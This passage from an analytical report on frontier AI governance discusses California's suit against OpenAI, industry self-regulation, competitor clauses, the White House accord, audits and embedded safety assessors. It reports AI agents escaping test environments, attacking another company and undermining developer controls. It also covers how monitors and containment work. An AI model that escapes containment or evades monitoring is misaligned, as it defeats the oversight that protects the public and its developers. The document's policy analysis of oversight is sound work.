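The lack of an assessment for loss of control is harder to excuse, because the older framework has no category for this risk and its ratings cannot substitute for that assessment. In the newer framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of this kind of harm and publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks.

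OpenAI's best defence is probably its own wording. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and warned that most of its loss-of-control tiers were still exploratory. That may excuse the lack of a number, but it is a weaker excuse for having no section on loss of control, especially in the months after hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

### California's suit against OpenAI

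On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls over the Hugging Face attack. On its title page, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Both laws are older than SB 53, which the title page does not cite.

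The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models could carry out cyber attacks, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs that they were already escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

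Careful developers deliberately omit or remove protections from models during experiments, because testers have to do this to find out how dangerous a model is. In one part of its complaint, the state objects to OpenAI doing so. The state's case looks stronger on containment and monitoring, because a developer that removes a model's own restraints has more reason to isolate and monitor it, and OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests.

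The state also wants to know how often this has happened. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, and no one outside OpenAI can tell how serious each one was without the company's records.

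In Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company was working constructively with the attorney general and supported "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

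The comparison with other laboratories would carry some weight in a negligence case, within the limits of *The T.J. Hooper*. It is much less useful against a claim of deception. If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its tests closely and it did not, the statement would be false whatever its rivals did. Voluntary promises therefore have some legal force, since even a policy that SB 53 does not cover can be evidence that a company misled people. OpenAI's changes since July are more relevant to what a court should order, because a judge may see less need to impose safeguards that the company has already adopted.

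California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for each of one million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion.

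A court order could affect OpenAI more than the penalties would. The state wants a judge to make the company stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. The judge might have to specify how thoroughly OpenAI must isolate its tests and how quickly someone must respond to an alert, so that the company could follow the order. ISO 42001 and NIST's framework leave those decisions to the company.

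## Does following an industry standard make an organisation safer?

If certified companies have fewer accidents than uncertified ones, following the standard may have made them safer (improvement), or companies that were already safe may have been more likely to seek a certificate (selection). A customer who just wants a careful supplier can rely on the certificate either way. A government deciding whether to make the standard compulsory needs to know which explanation is right, because if selection explains the whole difference, careless companies will get the certificate and stay careless.

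### Improvement or selection?

In this invented example, some factories get a safety certificate halfway through a ten-year period. The figures are accidents per 1,000 workers per year.

| Factories | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Uncertified, but similar to the certified ones at the start | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| All uncertified | 16 | 14 | −2 |

By the end, the certified factories had half as many accidents as the uncertified ones, but most of that gap existed before the factories had certificates. The certified factories' own improvement, from 10 accidents per 1,000 workers to 7, also overstates the standard's effect, because similar factories without certificates went from 10 to 8 in the same years, perhaps by buying the same safer machines. That leaves a reduction of one accident per 1,000 workers as the effect of the standard.

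A certified factory may have fewer accidents for reasons other than the standard. It might, for example, have hired an energetic safety manager who fixed the machines and also applied for the certificate. Accidents would then have fallen even without the standard, and comparing accident rates alone would not reveal this.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but did not limit how much pollution a company could release. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could set its own target, and using less office paper might count towards it.

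Members assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally release in its line of business that year, and based its score on the difference:

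relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A facility with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. This is fairer than comparing total pollution, which would mostly show that big plants release more than small ones.

Selection worked in the opposite direction from the factory example. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join, as were large and well-known companies. King and Lenox suggest that heavy polluters had more to gain from the protection of a respectable programme. Members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that membership failed to help than that it did harm.

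The programme did worse in a later comparison of more than 3,000 plants, which ran to 2001. Plants whose owners had joined released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants whose owners had not.

Many members could still truthfully report large cuts under Responsible Care, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. One possible explanation is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care may have made the industry cleaner while doing little to improve its own members' performance.

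The study is limited because it measured routine releases, not accidents. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three problems that can ruin a programme like this. The worst companies may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection). Members may neglect the hard work once they have joined (moral hazard). Any company can benefit from the industry's improved reputation without helping to improve it (free riding). *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study of Responsible Care, had also found collective action problems, in which each company gains by leaving the effort to the others.

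### Standards with outside auditors

Standards that require an outside audit have a better, though unspectacular, record. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted it were more likely to stay in business, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. A small effect on safety is unsurprising, because ISO 9001 is mainly meant to give customers a consistent product.

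OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for workplace safety itself. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used American injury records to compare certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Certification led to about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses. This is the most encouraging result for AI standards, because ISO 42001 also relies on an externally audited management system.

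Still, workplace injuries are common enough for managers to learn from. A factory that changes how it stores ladders will know within a year or two whether fewer people fall, but an AI developer that changes its release procedure to prevent a catastrophe may never know whether the change made any difference. The evidence from OHSAS 18001 therefore applies better to frequent, modest harms, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool missing tumours, than to the extreme risks that frontier safety frameworks cover.

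### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives learn each other's grades, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could ruin their companies too.

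INPO can also turn to the government. According to King and Lenox, it has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose detailed study of INPO they cite, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and because the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The industry also had the unusual advantages of few companies and regulation that limited competition between them, so an operator that stopped to fix a problem was less likely to lose customers to a rival.

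### What the more successful programmes have in common

| Programme | Who checks | What a failing member risks | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The member itself | Embarrassment in front of other members | No improvement over non-members |
| ISO 9001 | Outside auditors | Losing the certificate | Slightly lower injury rates |
| OHSAS 18001 | Outside auditors | Losing the certificate | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
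| INPO | Inspectors from the industry's own institute | Embarrassment, then the regulator | Probably large, but with no comparison group |

Outside inspection and the threat of a penalty both seem to matter. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King adds that effective programmes have forums where members can negotiate new rules as conditions change. Four programmes that differ in many other ways are too few to prove any of this, but the pattern fits Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires both a judge and a possible consequence. The chemical association apparently drew a similar lesson, because it later required its members to get independent certification.

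King and Lenox propose that "informed outsiders" should impose penalties. They need to be outsiders so that they will not use the rules against a competitor or spare a friend, and informed so that members cannot fool them. A trade association has trouble imposing penalties itself, partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can punish one another.

The AI industry shares one of INPO's advantages, since only a few companies build the most capable models. It lacks others, because those companies compete fiercely and nobody checks whether members of the Frontier Model Forum follow its papers.

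### Has anyone measured the effect of an AI standard?

No published study seems to have examined whether organisations that follow ISO 42001, NIST's framework or any other AI standard have fewer accidents than similar organisations that do not. The standards are new, and organisations have had only about three years to adopt ISO 42001. There may never be enough frontier developers for a statistical comparison.

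The lack of comparable data is a bigger obstacle. King and Lenox could study chemical plants because American law had required every large plant to report its emissions in the same way since 1987, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent record. A company might even appear less safe after adopting a standard, because one of the first things a good standard requires is a way to notice and log incidents. Researchers would need a count of harms that did not depend on the company's own reporting, such as injuries recorded by hospitals or security breaches reported by the victims.

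Until someone collects such data, the claim that AI standards make organisations safer is based on analogy with other industries. That analogy supports expecting a modest improvement in safety where there are outside audits, and little or none where companies assess themselves.

### What does "in line with the industry" tell an outsider?

A company without a certificate can still argue that it does what its rivals do, but the comparison doesn't measure the danger. If testers get past Calder's safeguards in 4 of 60 attempts, and past its rivals' in 5 of 60 on average, Calder does better than its rivals do on average. But whether 4 in 60 is safe enough depends on what an attacker could do with Heron after getting through.

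Rank tells outsiders even less if the whole industry is doing badly. SaferAI's scores for the 12 published frontier safety frameworks suggest that it is. The median framework earned 18% of the available marks, and the best, Anthropic's, earned 34%. The peer ceiling, which combines the best existing commitments, was 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues found the same pattern outside governance:

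| Area | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |

A developer with a typical framework could therefore improve it a great deal by adopting practices other companies already use. But even a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would miss nearly half the marks, because some practices are weak everywhere. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of.

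Anthropic acknowledges a gap of this kind in its own policy, which lists its plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts who know how to develop new biological weapons, it recommends protections strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers from stealing or misusing the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise governments on spotting the threat. A company could therefore match Anthropic, the highest scorer in SaferAI's study, and still fall short of what Anthropic considers necessary.

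Following common practice can also serve as a kind of insurance. King and Lenox observe that after an accident, a company could point to its membership of Responsible Care as proof that it had followed accepted practice. That may help in court, but it affects who pays for an accident more than whether one happens. They also worry that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen". Companies that all adopt the same code look alike to outsiders, who could otherwise tell the careful ones from the rest by how each responded to public pressure.

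### Competitor clauses

Comparison with rivals becomes more dangerous when a company's own rules include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safety requirements based on what other developers do.

OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it accepts three conditions:

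- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the previous version of its framework, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause about rivals may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

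Anthropic has gone further and built its whole policy around the problem. Under its earlier policy, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, it has separated the plans it expects to carry out regardless from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It does promise to delay development if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise no longer applies once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, which is when the temptation to cut corners would probably be greatest.

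Anthropic also has rules for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to the danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it by themselves. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and admit when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. These procedures are better than OpenAI's because they take the decision away from the executives who feel the competition most directly.

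Google DeepMind and Meta had looser versions in 2025. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. Meta had no explicit clause, but it reserved its most serious risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which excluded any model that offered only what a rival's model already did. Both companies issued new documents in April 2026, so their current wording may differ.

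How dangerous a model looks depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous for biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Reckless rivals can't change that comparison, though OpenAI could respond to them by requiring weaker safeguards. A test like Meta's compares a new model with what is already available, so each dangerous release makes the next one look less dangerous.

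### How several clauses could lower everyone's safeguards

Suppose Calder and two rivals, Merle and Tarn, each block 98% of attempts to misuse their models, and all three have a clause like OpenAI's. A new company, Newcombe, then releases an equally capable model that blocks only 80%.

1. Calder confirms what Newcombe has done. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can already use Newcombe's, so Calder concludes that relaxing its own safeguards would add little danger. It announces a cut to 90%.
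2. Merle now has two competitors whose models refuse fewer requests, and some of its customers are leaving. It cuts its safeguards to 88%.
3. Tarn follows, with a cut to 85%.
4. After a scandal, Newcombe improves its safeguards to 98%.

All three companies could argue that they had met OpenAI's conditions. Each announced its decision, stayed above Newcombe's 80% and judged correctly that it was adding little to the risk at the time. But Tarn's model is now the weakest on the market, and an attacker who looks for the weakest model will succeed in 15% of attempts. If the three companies had not made these decisions, the figure would be 2%.

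The damage stayed hidden until the last step because Newcombe's model was the easiest to misuse until then. It lasts because the clause contains no promise to restore the old safeguards once the rival improves. Adding that promise would be simple, but a company might find it hard to keep once its customers were used to a more permissive product.

OpenAI's third condition does stop a company from dragging the market below the weakest developer's level, because the company has to stay *above* that developer. If it only had to match its rivals, it could end up at 80% with everyone else. But if Newcombe or anyone else later released a still weaker model, the others could start another round of cuts. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards in this way.

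This is a possible outcome rather than an observed one. Requiring rigorous confirmation should also slow the process, because companies keep many details of their safeguards secret.

### Would stopping alone make the world less safe?

The companies' best reply is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. Anthropic argues that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, where he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

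How persuasive this is depends on what a pause does to the rivals. Suppose Calder's next model carries a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its only rival's carries a 3% chance. If both companies go ahead, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 4%

If Calder stops and the rival carries on as before, the chance falls to 3%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk above about 4%, an increase of roughly a third. That could happen if the rival had been relying on Calder's safety research, or if Calder's customers gave the rival the money to move faster. But the rival may have been hurrying because of Calder, in which case a pause might make both of them safer.

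The argument is stronger against leaving the field for years than against a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI's two pauses between August and October 2026 hurt the company somewhat, but no one else took over the industry as a result, and OpenAI had a new leading model by November.

Every company can also use this argument, since each can regard itself as the careful one. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but it changed its policy in advance because it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, accepts part of the company's case, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. But it warns that other developers may treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

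### Can shared standards raise the floor?

Companies copy good practices from each other as well as bad ones. OpenAI says its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel a feature of Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on a proposal that METR was the first to make. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to claim the measure is impractical. GovAI hopes that others will copy Anthropic's new risk reports.

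Companies copy easy improvements from each other, such as a better report format. Copying does less to spread changes that put a company at a disadvantage, such as delaying a launch, because the first company to adopt them bears the whole disadvantage and others may never follow. A binding agreement is meant to solve this by holding every developer to the same requirement, so that none falls behind competitors by meeting it.

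OpenAI has been calling for such an agreement since September 2026. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it asked for common measurements and shared incident-reporting procedures. Its November proposal would go further and require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they take a model past each of a series of agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) lists perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one suggested yardstick. OpenAI has not said exactly where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. Without those details, the proposal has the same weakness as the Responsible Care codes, which required companies to reduce their waste but did not specify by how much.

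Competitors will find it difficult to agree on the numbers. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described Sam Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed for slowing development, and predicted a "reality check" on how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree. Partial agreement is also risky. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's change to its policy, quotes an earlier warning that "incomplete enforcement could end up disadvantaging responsible actors". The warning covers regulation as well as voluntary promises, so a law that applied to only some developers could have the same effect.

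The nuclear industry's experience suggests that companies need a government to back such an agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives. A regulator can punish a company that breaks the agreement, which competition law may prevent its rivals from doing. It can also inspect every company's safeguards, so developers don't have to guess whether a competitor has relaxed its own.

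## Can outsiders tell whether internal review is working?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest the United States has come to such an agreement, and it leaves inspection to the companies and the auditors they choose. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies.

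### The White House accord

Mascellino describes the accord as four layers of control. The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some with Trump's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
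| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by January 31 |

This sensible design resembles the three lines model with an external auditor added. Both sets of auditors report to the directors' committee, so bad news doesn't have to pass through the chief executive. With this design, Calder's directors could have learned of the overruled recommendation before March.

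Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalties for a company that misses a date. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws but creates no new legal duty. Breaking a promise could still be expensive, because California is already suing OpenAI partly over what the company told the public about its safeguards. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk a similar claim.

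The deadlines are easier to meet than they look. A company can meet the commitment to hire an auditor just by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In early January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company says it has a team, an auditor and a roadmap, but they will learn almost nothing about whether the controls work.

The internal team's job also seems to have changed between September and December. The accord describes people who check the controls, while the December commitment describes a team that will "monitor model safety". Monitoring models is itself a control, so a team that did only this would need someone else to check its work. The difference may be loose drafting, but a company could use it to relabel its existing safety staff as the internal team.

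### What an auditor needs

An auditor can't assess a company's controls without a criterion, meaning a statement of what the controls should achieve. If Calder's standard requires staff to respond "promptly" to alerts, almost any response will pass. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is much easier to audit, because an auditor could take 50 such alerts and count how often staff met the deadline.

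The accord's timetable is in the wrong order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place. The standards are internal, so each company will probably write its own. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company met a very weak standard.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the related criticism that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. For example, an auditor might check controls it helped to design, or agree to leave the main risks out of scope. Desai discloses in the article that she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who can do this work. That is a reason for caution about her support for accreditation,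 but the gaps she identifies are real.

Auditors also need to see evidence beyond what the company selects for them. Approved test reports can show that the company tests its models, but an auditor who wants to know whether managers ignore bad results also needs meeting minutes, messages and abandoned drafts.

How much outsiders learn from an audit depends on the auditor's right to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and one definition of confidential information covered their own work and the terms of the contract. A reader of a published test therefore couldn't tell what OpenAI had removed, or even whether it had the right to remove anything.

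Finally, auditors need to be independent enough to risk losing the client. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. The directors' committee could reduce that incentive by hiring the auditor itself, fixing the fee for several years and publishing its reasons if it ended the contract early. Refusing payment does not remove the incentive completely, because an unpaid assessor still needs the company's permission to return.

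### What outside reviewers have found

Outside reviewers have changed how OpenAI assesses a risk. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outsiders who reviewed this method recommended improvements. OpenAI adopted some, recorded which ones, and gave its reasons for rejecting the rest. Those reasons let an outsider judge the company's response as well as the advice.

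METR has gone further at Anthropic by comparing the company's public claims with its private evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, because the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not claim that the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

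The next disagreement was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the work had sped up a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

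METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. That seems right, because although Anthropic's sentence was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. When METR later varied its assumptions about one set of benchmark scores, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The public version omitted a doubt that Anthropic had recorded internally.

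The doubt mattered because Anthropic has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could make this comparison because it had unusually good access. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented". Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

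Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much less evidence than METR did. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could speed up other AI developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

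Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, citing an Associated Press report, he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help rivals go faster. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

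McCandlish's defence is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to a reckless competitor. But this is only a reason not to publish the evidence. Anthropic could still show it to a regulator or a second evaluator without helping any rival. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let someone other than METR see the redacted material.

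Anthropic had more control over an earlier, lighter METR review, which covered another part of the same August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A veto makes even the published reviews harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell how many others a company blocked.

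### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has tried a different arrangement, in which outsiders work inside the company. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether monitoring would reveal it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
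| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably the monitors too | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

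Some of the details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of the four appears to have published results by early December, and Transluce had barely started.

Transluce has better access than most outside testers. It can use several models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. It can also examine records of earlier tests and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Under the 2025 contracts, such refusals might not have become public.

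This access is still less than Sam Altman promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

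OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair answer for a first attempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right both to welcome the choice of assessors and value their work, and to argue that the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

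The missing messages matter more for understanding how the company makes decisions than for testing a model. Test records can show that a model misbehaved, but an assessor would want to read the messages OpenAI's on-call staff sent each other on June 27 to find out why they let a cyber test continue that day.

Assessors also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other private information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only staff use. Under these terms, Transluce could have studied a model like the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack without telling the public what it found.

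Apollo's terms rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers restarted a test over her objections. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass its managers.

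*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier principles for assessors also asked for time to fix problems before findings were published. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

The directors may benefit from the assessments more than the public does. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases but has no visible staff of its own. This gives the committee a source of information that does not work for the chief executive. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives.

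Independence varies among the four. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI can reject individual Transluce staff, but the stated purpose is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire looks more like a contractor, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down.

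GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before OpenAI's announcement, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. A six-week visit falls well short of that. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

All four assessments examine models, tests or monitors. None is designed to find out whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives good advice or whether managers follow it. An audit of internal review would also have to examine the company's practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this broader task for outside assessors.

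### Could internal auditors do more?

Internal auditors could do some of this work without most of the access problems. In 2023 Schuett proposed that frontier developers set up internal audit units. The auditors would look for ineffective risk practices and give the directors a more accurate picture of the danger. Employees could also take their concerns to them.

At Calder, for example, an internal auditor could compare the review committee's minutes each month with the list of launches. She would notice if a model had skipped review or if the chief executive had overruled the committee, and she wouldn't need anyone's permission to read the messages explaining why. She could also follow every release, whereas an outside assessor on a six-week visit might see only one.

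Managers could still capture such a unit, but finding skilled auditors may be the harder problem at an AI company. A good accountant can check whether a committee met, but may not recognise that it approved a badly designed test. People with that expertise are scarce, and safety teams want to hire them too.

Outsiders also learn little directly from internal audit, because its reports normally stay inside the company. An external auditor could help by repeating a sample of the internal auditors' checks and publishing how often the results matched. The accord's second and third layers would allow this, provided the companies make auditing the internal team's job.

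### Protection for employees who report concerns

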